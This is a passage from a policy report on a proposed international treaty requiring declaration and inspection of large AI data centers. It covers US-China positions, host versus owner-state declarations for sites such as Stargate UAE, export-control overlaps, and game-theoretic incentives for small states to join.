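Permits and company filings reveal more about American sites than about Chinese ones. Suppose outsiders already know about 80% of America's 75 units of capacity and 20% of China's 15. Full declarations would then reveal 15 more units to Beijing, a fifth of American capacity, and 12 more to Washington, four fifths of Chinese capacity. The percentages are invented, but declarations would probably reveal a larger share of Chinese capacity than of American capacity.

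The wide range of published estimates shows how little outsiders know about China's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e of chips have been smuggled into the country. It also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs a credible count of China's computing power to know how China uses it, and expresses hope that Washington already has one in secret. If it does, a Chinese declaration would mostly let American officials check their own figures.

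Some information about Chinese sites is public, though. Epoch AI's researchers learned from a local government announcement that one Horinger building was almost ready, and they used a published figure for the share of server racks in use to help estimate its number of chips. Some details of American sites are also still undisclosed, such as which chips a building holds and how the operator has connected them.

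Beijing has a particular reason to value secrecy. The 2025 draft's register would include chips' serial numbers. If a manufacturer could match these to its sales records, American investigators might learn from a truthful Chinese register which chips smugglers had brought in and who had first bought them. Beijing would probably ask for a promise that nobody would use the register this way, which Washington might find hard to give while prosecuting smugglers.

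Declaring its total could also weaken China's position in talks about chip exports, whether the total is low or high. According to McGuire, the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it worried that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor. A low total would support McGuire's argument that Huawei is falling behind and that the controls should stay, while a high one would suggest that chips are getting past the controls and that they need tightening.

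### What the two governments have said

President Donald Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI and would not allow measures to stifle the technology. He also said that AI had some "bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) notes that the circulated excerpts of the speech included no new executive action or legislative proposal. The excerpts also contain nothing about declaring or inspecting data centers.

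At the same meeting, President Xi Jinping called AI an engine of growth and urged wider use of it. He also said it should remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China has presented itself as a supporter of global AI governance since at least July 2025, when it published an action plan on the subject and proposed a world AI cooperation organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. A year later, China Daily reported that states had signed an agreement on a global AI organization.

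After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries' leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him as calling the two countries "leading AI powers" that need to work together on governance. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

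Xi's state visit to Washington that month produced more detail. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and commits to the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text says "in November". In China's account of the talks, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said that the two sides could jointly prevent misuse. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

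On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had announced the dialogue's launch. The September texts commit the two governments to exchange views and communicate about incidents, but not to count chips, declare sites or admit inspectors. An incident channel could still help a later treaty, since most compliance disputes would begin with one side asking the other for an explanation.

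Neither the United States nor China joined the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on November 9, 2026. The call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed even though the US government did not. Google and Meta did not sign.

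### What analysts infer

Analysts disagree about the purpose and prospects of the talks. *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, published in May 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, inferred that Beijing wanted to buy time and forestall new tariffs and export controls. A Fudan University commentary (2026) on the same summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said that the meeting had made dialogue on AI more pragmatic. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, published by DigiChina, a forum at Stanford University, specialists considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

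McGuire thinks China's refusal to import some American chips that it badly needed was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better ones. If he is right, Beijing might offer disclosure in exchange for looser export controls. Each side would gain something it lacks, but every chip sold under such a deal would also change the ratio of American to Chinese computing power that a later freeze would lock in.

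Trump's words imply that he would oppose a freeze or a ceiling, since either would stop American companies from building. A treaty that required only disclosure would conflict less with what he said. His administration can also already hold back Chinese capacity without a treaty or inspections of American sites, since Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to export controls. A treaty would have to offer Washington something the controls cannot, such as a reliable count of China's chips or confidence about how China uses them. If smuggling or faster Chinese production weakened the controls, a treaty would become more attractive.

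### A council of two

Scher and colleagues respond to this concentration of capacity by giving the United States and China control of the treaty. In their draft, the two countries are the first members of the Executive Council that governs it. The council can admit other states, such as those with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want as many countries as possible to join the treaty, but joining would not automatically give a country a seat on the council.

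The main argument for a small council is that power in the treaty should reflect power outside it. An agreement on AI cannot work without the United States and China, so it has to accommodate their interests. A small council can also change the rules quickly as algorithms improve. A related argument is that the United States would have by far the most sites to open to inspection, and it is unlikely to let a majority of states with nothing to declare decide how often inspectors visit.

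The council doesn't distribute power in proportion to capacity, though. If votes matched the illustrative shares, the United States would have 75 of 100 and could pass any decision that needed a two-thirds majority by itself. If decisions needed 80 votes, it could still overrule China with five votes from other states. China would have a veto only if decisions needed more than 85 votes. Equal seats give China much more influence than its data centers would, because the treaty would fail if China refused to join.

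Choosing treaty members by their known large sites would not single out the United States and China, because Malaysia probably has a site above 500,000 H100 equivalents and China has no known site of even half that size. Other states have leverage without large data centers. Nvidia depends on Taiwan to make its processors and largely on South Korea for their memory, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes almost all of the most advanced chipmaking machines. If these suppliers ignored the treaty, limits on new chips would be hard to enforce.

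The states without a seat would have reason to object, because the draft would bind them too. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to join anyway. They propose offering these states security and access to AI infrastructure, and using economic sanctions if those benefits are not enough. A government that joined under such pressure, with no vote on the rules, might comply reluctantly and conceal what it could.

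The two members could also misuse their position by agreeing on lenient treatment for their own sensitive sites and strict inspections for everyone else's, or by blocking chip shipments to a country that was becoming a competitor. In a serious dispute, each could veto whatever the other proposed, leaving the treaty body unable to act when states most needed it to. More members would make collusion harder. But if each new member also received a veto, deadlock would become more likely, and the council would lose its speed, which is one of the main arguments for keeping it small.

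## States that host foreign-owned clusters

A treaty can require a data center to be declared by the state that hosts it or by the home state of the company that owns the chips inside. The choice affects which states have anything to declare. Google's site at Waltham Cross makes Britain one of four states with a known site above 100,000 H100 equivalents, but Google is an American company. If the treaty assigned declarations by ownership, the United States would declare Waltham Cross, and Britain would have no known site of that size to declare.

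### Counting by host and by owner

The host and owner states differ for each of these four sites:

| Site | Capacity (H100e) | Host state | Owner state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Waltham Cross | 124,000 | United Kingdom | United States |
| Oracle Batam | 84,000 | Indonesia | United States |
| Core42 at Lake Mariner | 72,000 | United States | United Arab Emirates |
| CoreWeave Norway | 51,000 | Norway | United States |

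If states had to declare the clusters they host, a threshold of 10,000 H100e would bind at least eight states. If they instead had to declare the clusters their companies own, Britain, Indonesia and Norway would probably no longer be bound, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) would be. The UAE had no known site of that size operating at home in November 2026, but G42's subsidiary Core42 owned one in New York State. Across that site and the three in Britain, Indonesia and Norway, the United States would have to declare a net 187,000 H100e more under the ownership rule.

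Owner states have useful records, because their companies know which chips they bought and where they sent them. But only the host government can order a facility on its territory to admit foreign inspectors. Ownership can also change in a day through a sale, and a company can hold its chips through a foreign subsidiary. Drafters would therefore have to define a company's home state. An American export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), goes by where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered.

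A treaty could also require declarations from both the host state and the owner's home state. If Norway declared 20,000 chips in CoreWeave's building and the United States declared 21,000 for the same building, inspectors would know to look for the missing 1,000. One government would still have to be accountable for the discrepancy, and the host is the more practical choice because it controls access to the site.

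### Who runs data centers outside the United States

International law gives both the host state and the operator's home state a claim to regulate a foreign-run data center, since a state may regulate conduct on its territory and its own companies abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi et al., 2025) reviewed 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States to estimate how far the home state's claim reaches.

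The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries, mainly with an AI search tool, and checked every entry by hand. For each project they recorded the investment and the operator, a company that runs the data center or provides cloud services from it but may not own the chips. The dataset includes about $360 billion of existing and planned investment and ends in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects had public chip counts, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity.

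| Home of the operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country (except China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for almost half of the investment, so their projects tend to be much larger than average. The main uncertainty is the 36% of investment with no identified operator. The American share could be anywhere from 48%, if American companies run none of that investment, to 84%, if they run all of it. Of the investment with a known operator, American companies account for 75%.

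Richardson and colleagues also report that about 53% of the investment is in data centers run by foreign companies. The figure appears to include Chinese companies' data centers in China, and without them it would be about 49%.

The search may have affected the results. The standard query was whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects", which probably favored government-backed projects over the commercial data centers that American cloud companies build. That would make the American share too low, although the lack of public data on China would make it too high.

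Richardson and colleagues then estimate how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could claim authority over. They start with an estimate that 54% of the capacity is on American soil and add the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76, or 76%

For AI data centers, the same calculation gives 80%. Epoch AI's newer, customs-based estimate puts 72% of the AI capacity added since 2022 in the United States and 10% in China. If American companies run 56% of the remaining 18%, the total is 82%.

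A legal claim gives a government control only if the company cooperates or the government can enforce the claim. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data stored abroad, and host governments may object. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington will have to negotiate such claims with those governments.

Hosts would face a similar problem under a treaty, because a foreign operator may hold the records they need for a declaration. A host can order the operator to report, but a small state may hesitate to punish a company it has worked hard to attract. The host's declarations would be more reliable if the owner state also joined the treaty and told its companies to cooperate.

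### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi could make the UAE, a small state, one of the largest declarers under the treaty. In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a one-gigawatt data center there as part of a planned five-gigawatt campus (*UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, which is controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, leads the project with American partners.

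On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* still listed the site as under construction, with no working capacity. It named G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. It projected 253,000 H100e and 200 megawatts in December 2026, and about 2.0 million H100e and 1,000 megawatts in January 2028, at a total capital cost of $37.9 billion.

Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on December 8 that the first two buildings are complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, the tests before a data center starts work, and that preparations for the next phase are beginning. Neither report says that the chips are running.

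The January 2028 date now looks too early. Epoch AI's latest satellite image of the site is from November 2025. In Epoch's optimistic schedule, work on eight more buildings would start a month later and take a year and a half, as it did for the first two. If work on those eight starts only now and takes as long, they will be ready in mid-2028.

Chip supply could delay the site further. One gigawatt requires roughly 500,000 chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so the first 200 megawatts would need about 100,000. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for G42, about a third of what the first 200 megawatts would need, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Epoch AI cites reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000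 advanced chips a year. At that rate, filling the full gigawatt would take five years with the same kind of chip, but less time with newer chips that each use more power.

The first phase of Stargate UAE alone would have 253,000 H100e, more than the combined 236,000 at the three Chinese sites with the best public estimates. The same developer is about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate, which would have about 126,000 H100e if it uses similar chips. At full size, Stargate UAE would have more capacity than Colossus 2 had in November 2026. The UAE might file only two declarations for large sites and still rank second to the United States by declared capacity.

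Under the 2025 draft treaty, the UAE's entry for the first two buildings alone would list about 100,000 serial numbers. The chips would probably be Emirati property, but the entry would show how much capacity OpenAI had in Abu Dhabi and how G42 and its American partners had built the cluster.

The UAE agreed to cut AI ties with China in return for American chips, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Sharing the entry with China, as the draft requires, could therefore put the UAE in a difficult position, and it would probably want Washington's consent before declaring the site.

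If the treaty required owner states to declare chips, and Oracle turned out to own these, the United States rather than the UAE would declare up to two million H100e. Under a host-state rule, the UAE would declare the site whether or not Oracle owned the chips.

Location is a sensitive part of the declaration because of the war that began in February 2026 between Iran and the United States and Israel. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that called Stargate UAE a potential target and included a map. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and that its location had not been public. Hosting American technology therefore already carries a military risk for the UAE, even without a treaty.

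Four people told Reuters that the UAE would probably spread the five-gigawatt project across the country. Two people briefed on the matter expected the first phase to stay where it is, with added protection. Officials are also considering underground sites, including some inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

If the rest were spread out, the UAE would have more sites to declare. The first two buildings should each have about 126,000 H100e, so another like them would exceed a threshold of 100,000 H100e on its own, but smaller ones could fall below it. Underground sites would also be harder to find in satellite images, so inspectors would rely more on what the UAE declared. They would need a way to tell protection against missiles from an attempt to hide chips.

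### Other host states

| Host state | Largest known site | Size | Likely owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | None known above 10,000 H100e | More than 6 gigawatts planned | Humain, a state-backed company |
| Malaysia | DayOne Nusajaya | 473 megawatts, probably about 584,000 H100e | Tenants of DayOne |
| Norway | Microsoft Narvik, due at the end of 2026 | 92 megawatts, 265,000 H100e | Microsoft or a supplier |
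| United Kingdom | Google Waltham Cross | 88 megawatts, 124,000 H100e | Google |
| France | None known above 10,000 H100e | No reliable estimate | Unknown |

Saudi Arabia's position is the most similar to the UAE's. In September 2026, Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centers, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. The newspaper describes such projects as central to Gulf plans for growth beyond oil and gas.

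Humain received approval for the same number of American chips as G42. *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, says that Humain planned to deploy about 600,000 Nvidia chips and that xAI would be the first customer for a site of roughly 500 megawatts. The approval covers about 6% of those chips. If Humain owns the chips, Saudi Arabia would have to declare them whether the treaty placed the duty on host states or owner states.

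The UAE also wants to export AI services. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presented them as a possible business. A registry could help that business by reassuring foreign customers, or harm it by exposing their use of the site.

Malaysia rents out space to foreign companies, and it probably wants to keep customers from as many countries as possible. Until November 2026, US export controls did not stop a foreign data center from renting computing power to a Chinese company that could not import the chips itself. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to an official opinion from 2009. A Malaysian operator could therefore buy from American suppliers and serve Chinese customers. Richardson and colleagues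 found reports of delays, cancellations or other setbacks for 30% of Malaysia's projects, compared with 12% in the whole dataset.

Norway would declare clusters built mainly for American companies. It gains investment and customers for its electricity, but has little say over the computing. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Norway and four other countries, though. Britain is in much the same position as Norway, with one large known site that belongs to an American company.

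France has its own cloud companies, such as OVH and Orange, and more reason to care about who controls a site. The European Commission describes data centers and cloud services within Europe as essential to the continent's sovereignty. A treaty could help governments pursue that sovereignty, because the duty to declare facilities would give them legal grounds to demand information from foreign operators on their territory. Without such a duty, a government may have less control over a local data center than it expects.

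### What hosts can offer and what they need

Hosts offer land, energy and capital, all of which American AI companies need in large amounts. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The UAE has also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In the Middle East Institute memo, Mohammed Soliman argues that Washington needs foreign sites to stay ahead of China in total computing power, and that Gulf data centers would let American companies serve customers in Asia and Africa.

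A host could also stay outside a treaty and attract companies that wanted to avoid inspections, but the United States could refuse to supply it with chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chip type they knew. China could not easily replace them, because Huawei would need about 2.3 years to produce two million H100e at its estimated 2026 rate. A haven for large clusters would therefore exist only if the United States tolerated it for at least several years.

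Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license to export advanced American chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Exports to any country also need a license if the chips are for a data center that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that were already doing so when the rule took effect have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license.

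The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with measures including import restrictions and further license requirements. Singapore is reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

The exemption makes it easier for an American company than for a Malaysian one to install chips in Malaysia. This will probably increase the share of foreign-owned chips in the five states. Malaysia and Indonesia could then have more to declare as hosts, while their own companies owned a smaller share of what they declared.

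Hosts have more bargaining power after the chips arrive. A government can tax, inspect or delay a working data center, and the foreign company that depends on it can't quickly move the work elsewhere. Installed chips also keep running if Washington refuses the next license. But they lose value as faster ones appear, and the host then needs new licenses to stay competitive. The UAE's position is weak now because most of its planned chips haven't arrived, and it would be stronger with a gigawatt in operation.

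If the United States joined a treaty, it could make membership a condition of its export licenses, and most Gulf hosts would find that hard to refuse. If it stayed out, it could use the same licenses to discourage hosts from declaring American-run sites. Most of these hosts would probably follow the American decision, so negotiators could win or lose several states at once.

### Export conditions and treaty declarations

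Companies that receive American chips already have to report on them. The U.S. Department of Commerce made its approvals for G42 and Humain conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and its export bureau monitors compliance. The Middle East Institute memo urged the department in January 2026 to publish these requirements so that companies could plan for them.

An earlier public program suggests what they might include. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centers get approval in advance. Operators might have to provide details of their customers and security measures, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024), and the host government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. A host that gave this assurance had already accepted some responsibility to another state for a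 site on its territory.

The November 2026 rule also requires data centers to examine who their customers are and who owns them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" amount of computing as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits:

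TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 758 H100 chips

The threshold applies to the computing power supplied to restricted customers, so a site can be much larger without reaching it. It also covers data centers in different places that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing the work among sites. A treaty could use a similar clause for a dispersed campus like the one the UAE is considering.

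An operator has to know how much computing power it supplies to its customers in order to follow the export rule. An operator in the Gulf or Malaysia could probably use its existing records to compile most of the information that Article V of the 2025 draft treaty would require, which does not include customers' names. Declaring would therefore take little staff time, although the draft's inspections, notices of chip movements and approvals would add to the burden.

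| Feature | American export conditions | Treaty declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Mainly companies | The host government |
| Who receives the report | The US government | The treaty body and, in the 2025 draft, the United States and China |
| Which chips | Those under US export controls | All AI chips above the threshold, including Huawei's |
| Which sites | Sites outside the United States | Sites in every member state |
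| Who can change the terms | The US government | The treaty's members or its governing council |

A UAE declaration of G42's chips would give the United States little new information, since it should already have much of it, but the information would be new to China and any other government that received it. The drawback for the UAE lies less in collecting the information than in who sees it. The terms of the US export approvals might even forbid sharing some of it, and other negotiators can't check because those terms are secret. The United States could remove this obstacle by stating in its licenses that a host may report the chips to a treaty body.

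Export conditions also give the host no information about sites in the United States. Under a treaty, the UAE and the United States would both open their data centers to inspection, which some hosts may find fairer. The treaty would be unlikely to replace export licenses, though. Washington uses the licenses to limit Chinese access to American chips, and would have little reason to stop if China joined the treaty. Gulf hosts would therefore probably have to meet both sets of requirements.

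The overlap would be smaller in Norway and Britain, which are not among the five states in the new license rule. American companies there may already have all the information a declaration requires, but the host governments would have to start collecting it.

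## States without large clusters and their reasons to join or stay out

Most states have no known AI data center above 10,000 H100e. A state in this group that joined a treaty with that threshold would give up little now, but it would lose the chance to host uninspected sites later. If it stayed out, it would keep that chance and still get most of the treaty's safety benefit, because inspections in Texas or Inner Mongolia lower the risk of an AI disaster for non-members too.

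### When joining pays

A government could compare what it would gain in a typical year as a member and as a non-member. Joining pays if

*S* + *D* + *A* + *pM* − *C* > *S* + *pqN*

where:

- *S* is the safety the treaty provides whether or not this state joins
- *D* is the extra safety the state gets because it has joined
- *A* is the value of benefits reserved for members, such as shared computing
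- *C* is the cost of membership
- *p* is the chance that the state will want a large data center
- *M* is what an inspected data center would earn it as a member
- *N* is what an uninspected one would earn it as a non-member
- *q* is the chance that a non-member can get the chips

*S* is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

*D* + *A* + *pM* > *C* + *pqN*

A small state has no more reason to join a very effective treaty than a mediocre one, unless its own membership makes a difference or members get something outsiders can't.

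Estria, a fourth invented state, has no data centers, like Corvo, but plans to build. Corvo has a 2% chance of wanting a large site, and Estria has a 60% chance. A site would earn either state $80 million a year if inspected and $100 million if not, because some companies would pay more to avoid inspectors. Membership costs Corvo $2 million a year and Estria $9 million, because Estria needs a full inspection office. The extra safety from joining is worth $1 million to each. The table shows the two sides of the inequality in millions of dollars a year.

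| Terms of the treaty | Corvo: for joining | Corvo: against | Estria: for joining | Estria: against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inducements | 2.6 | 4.0 | 49 | 69 |
| Shared computing worth $5 million to each member | 7.6 | 4.0 | 54 | 69 |
| Non-members have only a 10% chance of getting chips | 2.6 | 2.2 | 49 | 15 |
| Both | 7.6 | 2.2 | 54 | 15 |

Without inducements, Corvo and Estria both stay out. Shared computing brings in Corvo but not Estria. Limits on chip sales strongly affect Estria, which joins once a non-member's chance of getting chips falls below two thirds. They have little effect on Corvo, which hardly wants the chips.

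Two published models of AI agreements compare membership with a worse alternative. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), that alternative is a race with no agreement, and a country accepts monitoring only if cooperation is still better for it after subtracting the burden of monitoring. At the paper's baseline values, cooperation is worth 1.5 units more than the race, and monitoring subtracts 27 units for each expected finding per month. A country would therefore accept at most 1.5 ÷ 27 expected findings per month, or about one every 18 months. By the paper's deterrence formula, that level of monitoring would deter cheating only if a secret project remained detectable for about seven months.

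The other model, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), suggests that even a country with an 80% chance of winning an AI race might do better by joining. If it still refused, a rival that was behind could offer it concessions.

Both models describe rivals that can each prevent an agreement by refusing it. But if Corvo refuses, the treaty still goes ahead, and Corvo gets the safety benefits without joining.

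### Free riding and the size of a treaty

Economists who study environmental treaties call this free riding. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) started from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between states. A treaty therefore lasts only if no member would gain by leaving, and it stops growing when no outsider would gain by joining.

An example shows how small such a treaty can be. Suppose each of 190 states can pay 5 for an action that gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state acts alone, because it would pay 5 to get 2. If three states act together, each gets 6, a net gain of 1. None of the three has a reason to leave, because the other two would then get only 4 each for a cost of 5, so they would stop too and the state that left would lose its benefit. A fourth state has no reason to join, because its net gain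 would be 3 (a benefit of 8 minus the cost of 5), and it already gets 6 without paying. The treaty therefore stays at three members, although each state would have a net gain of 375 if all 190 took part.

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that early models, including Barrett's, typically predicted that two or three states would join a treaty unless it offered further incentives. But the number depends on the problem. Barrett's simulations gave anything from two signatories to every state, according to *Self-enforcing international environmental agreements revisited* (Rubio and Ulph, 2006). Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* concludes that a self-enforcing treaty can keep about 200 states as members only when the gains from cooperating are small.

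The members of an AI treaty would be much more unequal than those in the example. The United States and China resemble members of the group of three, since the treaty would fail if either left. Corvo resembles the fourth state. It would contribute a promise not to become a haven for uninspected sites, which matters little while it has no such sites.

Models in which states are unequal also suggest that a long list of members can be misleading. Pavlova and de Zeeuw, cited by Grabisch and colleagues, found that large stable agreements form only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. An AI treaty could similarly gain 150 members that have no large clusters to declare and still leave most of the world's computing capacity uninspected.

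Trade penalties can change the result. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett explains that if members impose sanctions on outsiders, each state prefers to join once enough others have. Suppose that in the example each member's refusal to trade lowers a non-member's payoff by 0.1. Joining lowers a state's payoff by 3 on balance, so a state does better by joining once the treaty has more than 30 members. In an AI treaty, which states joined would matter more than how many. A non-member could ignore sanctions from 30 states that make no chips, but four or five others could cut off almost its entire chip supply.

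Charging a country for withdrawal can also make a larger agreement stable, as Grabisch and colleagues found. Under the 2025 draft treaty, a state that withdraws has 12 months in which it must help neutralize its large clusters, according to a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft. Corvo would lose almost nothing under this rule, so it could join now and leave before it built anything. Estria might expect to lose a working data center if it ever left, and could treat that as a reason not to join.

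### Relocation to non-parties

Companies might move to a state outside the treaty to escape inspections. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects firms there could undercut competitors that pay for compliance, and that those competitors would then lobby their own governments against joining. Firms that moved would also bring jobs and tax revenue to the host state, which other governments would consider when deciding whether to join.

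In the inequality, relocation raises *N*, the value of an uninspected site. Suppose *N* rises from $100 million to $150 million a year as more companies look for a haven. If anyone can buy chips, the total against Estria joining rises from 69 to 99, far above the 49 in favor. If non-members have only a 10% chance of getting chips, it rises from 15 to 18, and Estria still joins. *N* would not keep rising indefinitely, because each new haven would compete with the existing ones for the same companies.

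No such treaty exists yet for companies to avoid. The closest case is the Chinese companies that rented computing power in Malaysia, moving their work abroad while the companies and most of their staff presumably stayed in China.

Moving a large cluster is much harder, because the chips depend on a few suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and think that only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. If all four governments enforced the treaty, a non-party could not buy a large new cluster from the usual suppliers.

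Refusing to sell chips to the countries that make them would be a weak threat, so the treaty would need other ways to bring these suppliers in. Taiwan's legal status is also a problem, because many governments do not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

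Chips already in a non-party would lose importance fairly quickly. A cluster of 100,000 H100e has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site. If the record for a single site kept doubling every seven months, that figure would fall to about 0.6% in two years. The cluster's chips would also wear out, and the owner would have trouble replacing them.

There are still ways around a ban on sales:

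- **Smuggling.** Smugglers have brought many chips into China despite American controls. Few other countries have as many buyers or as much money to spend, but a haven would need far fewer chips.
- **Huawei.** If China stayed out of the treaty, Huawei could supply other non-parties, although Chinese companies would probably want most of its limited output for themselves.
- **Better algorithms.** With a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, a site with 1,000 H100e could do in four years what takes 81,000 today.
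- **People.** Researchers can move more easily than clusters. The MIRI team notes that few people can advance the leading models, so even a handful of departures could matter.

The draft tries to stop the last two by forbidding members and their citizens from funding, teaching or assisting banned research anywhere. A treaty that only required declarations would ban no research, so it would have no such rule. It would depend almost entirely on limiting the supply of chips, which should prevent anyone from building a rival to Colossus 2 in a non-party state, but not a site of a few thousand H100e.

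### What members would get

Article VI of the 2025 draft uses the chip supply as both a reward and a penalty.

| Product | Sales between members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval presumed, with tracking | Refusal presumed |
| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the Executive Council agrees unanimously | Refusal presumed |
| Other advanced chips | No restriction | Only with the treaty body's authorization |

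The last row could matter most to a state like Corvo. The draft defines advanced chips as those made with a 28-nanometer or newer process, which includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops. Even a government with no interest in AI data centers would need these chips. The treaty body could routinely authorize their sale to the state, but the state would have to rely on that body's goodwill. A penalty this broad would be hard to justify in a treaty meant only to make large data centers more transparent.

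The rule for manufacturing equipment is stricter because a state could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. Chips become obsolete within a few years, but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. The United States and China could each veto any country's attempt to make its own AI chips.

Article VI also has a gap that weakens the incentive to join. A non-party could still rent chips in a member state over the internet, provided it used them within the treaty's limits. Renting chips may serve Corvo as well as owning them. Scher and colleagues say members could go further and block non-parties from renting chips or using AI models remotely. This would increase the pressure to join, but it would also hurt hospitals and companies in non-party countries.

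Shared computing is the main incentive to join for a state that doesn't plan to build large clusters. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to the coalition's clusters for socially beneficial uses, and having richer members help poorer ones with money and technical advice. It expects small countries to worry most about monitoring costs, which are large relative to their economies. A treaty could also impose fewer duties on states with little to declare. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) had already discussed using control over computing to redistribute AI development across countries.

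Such an offer need not be expensive. Based on Epoch AI's cost estimate and the average capacity per megawatt of the sites it has located, a pool of 10,000 H100e would cost about $360 million to build. Ten regional pools would cost about $3.6 billion, roughly a tenth of the projected cost of Stargate UAE.

Barrett argues that payments made the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, attractive to poor countries, but that the main difficulty then became making sure rich countries paid. A computing pool would also depend on rich members continuing to pay, and its owners could cut off access during a dispute. A legal right to a fixed amount of computing would be a more reliable benefit for members than a general promise of access.

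### The chemical and nuclear precedents

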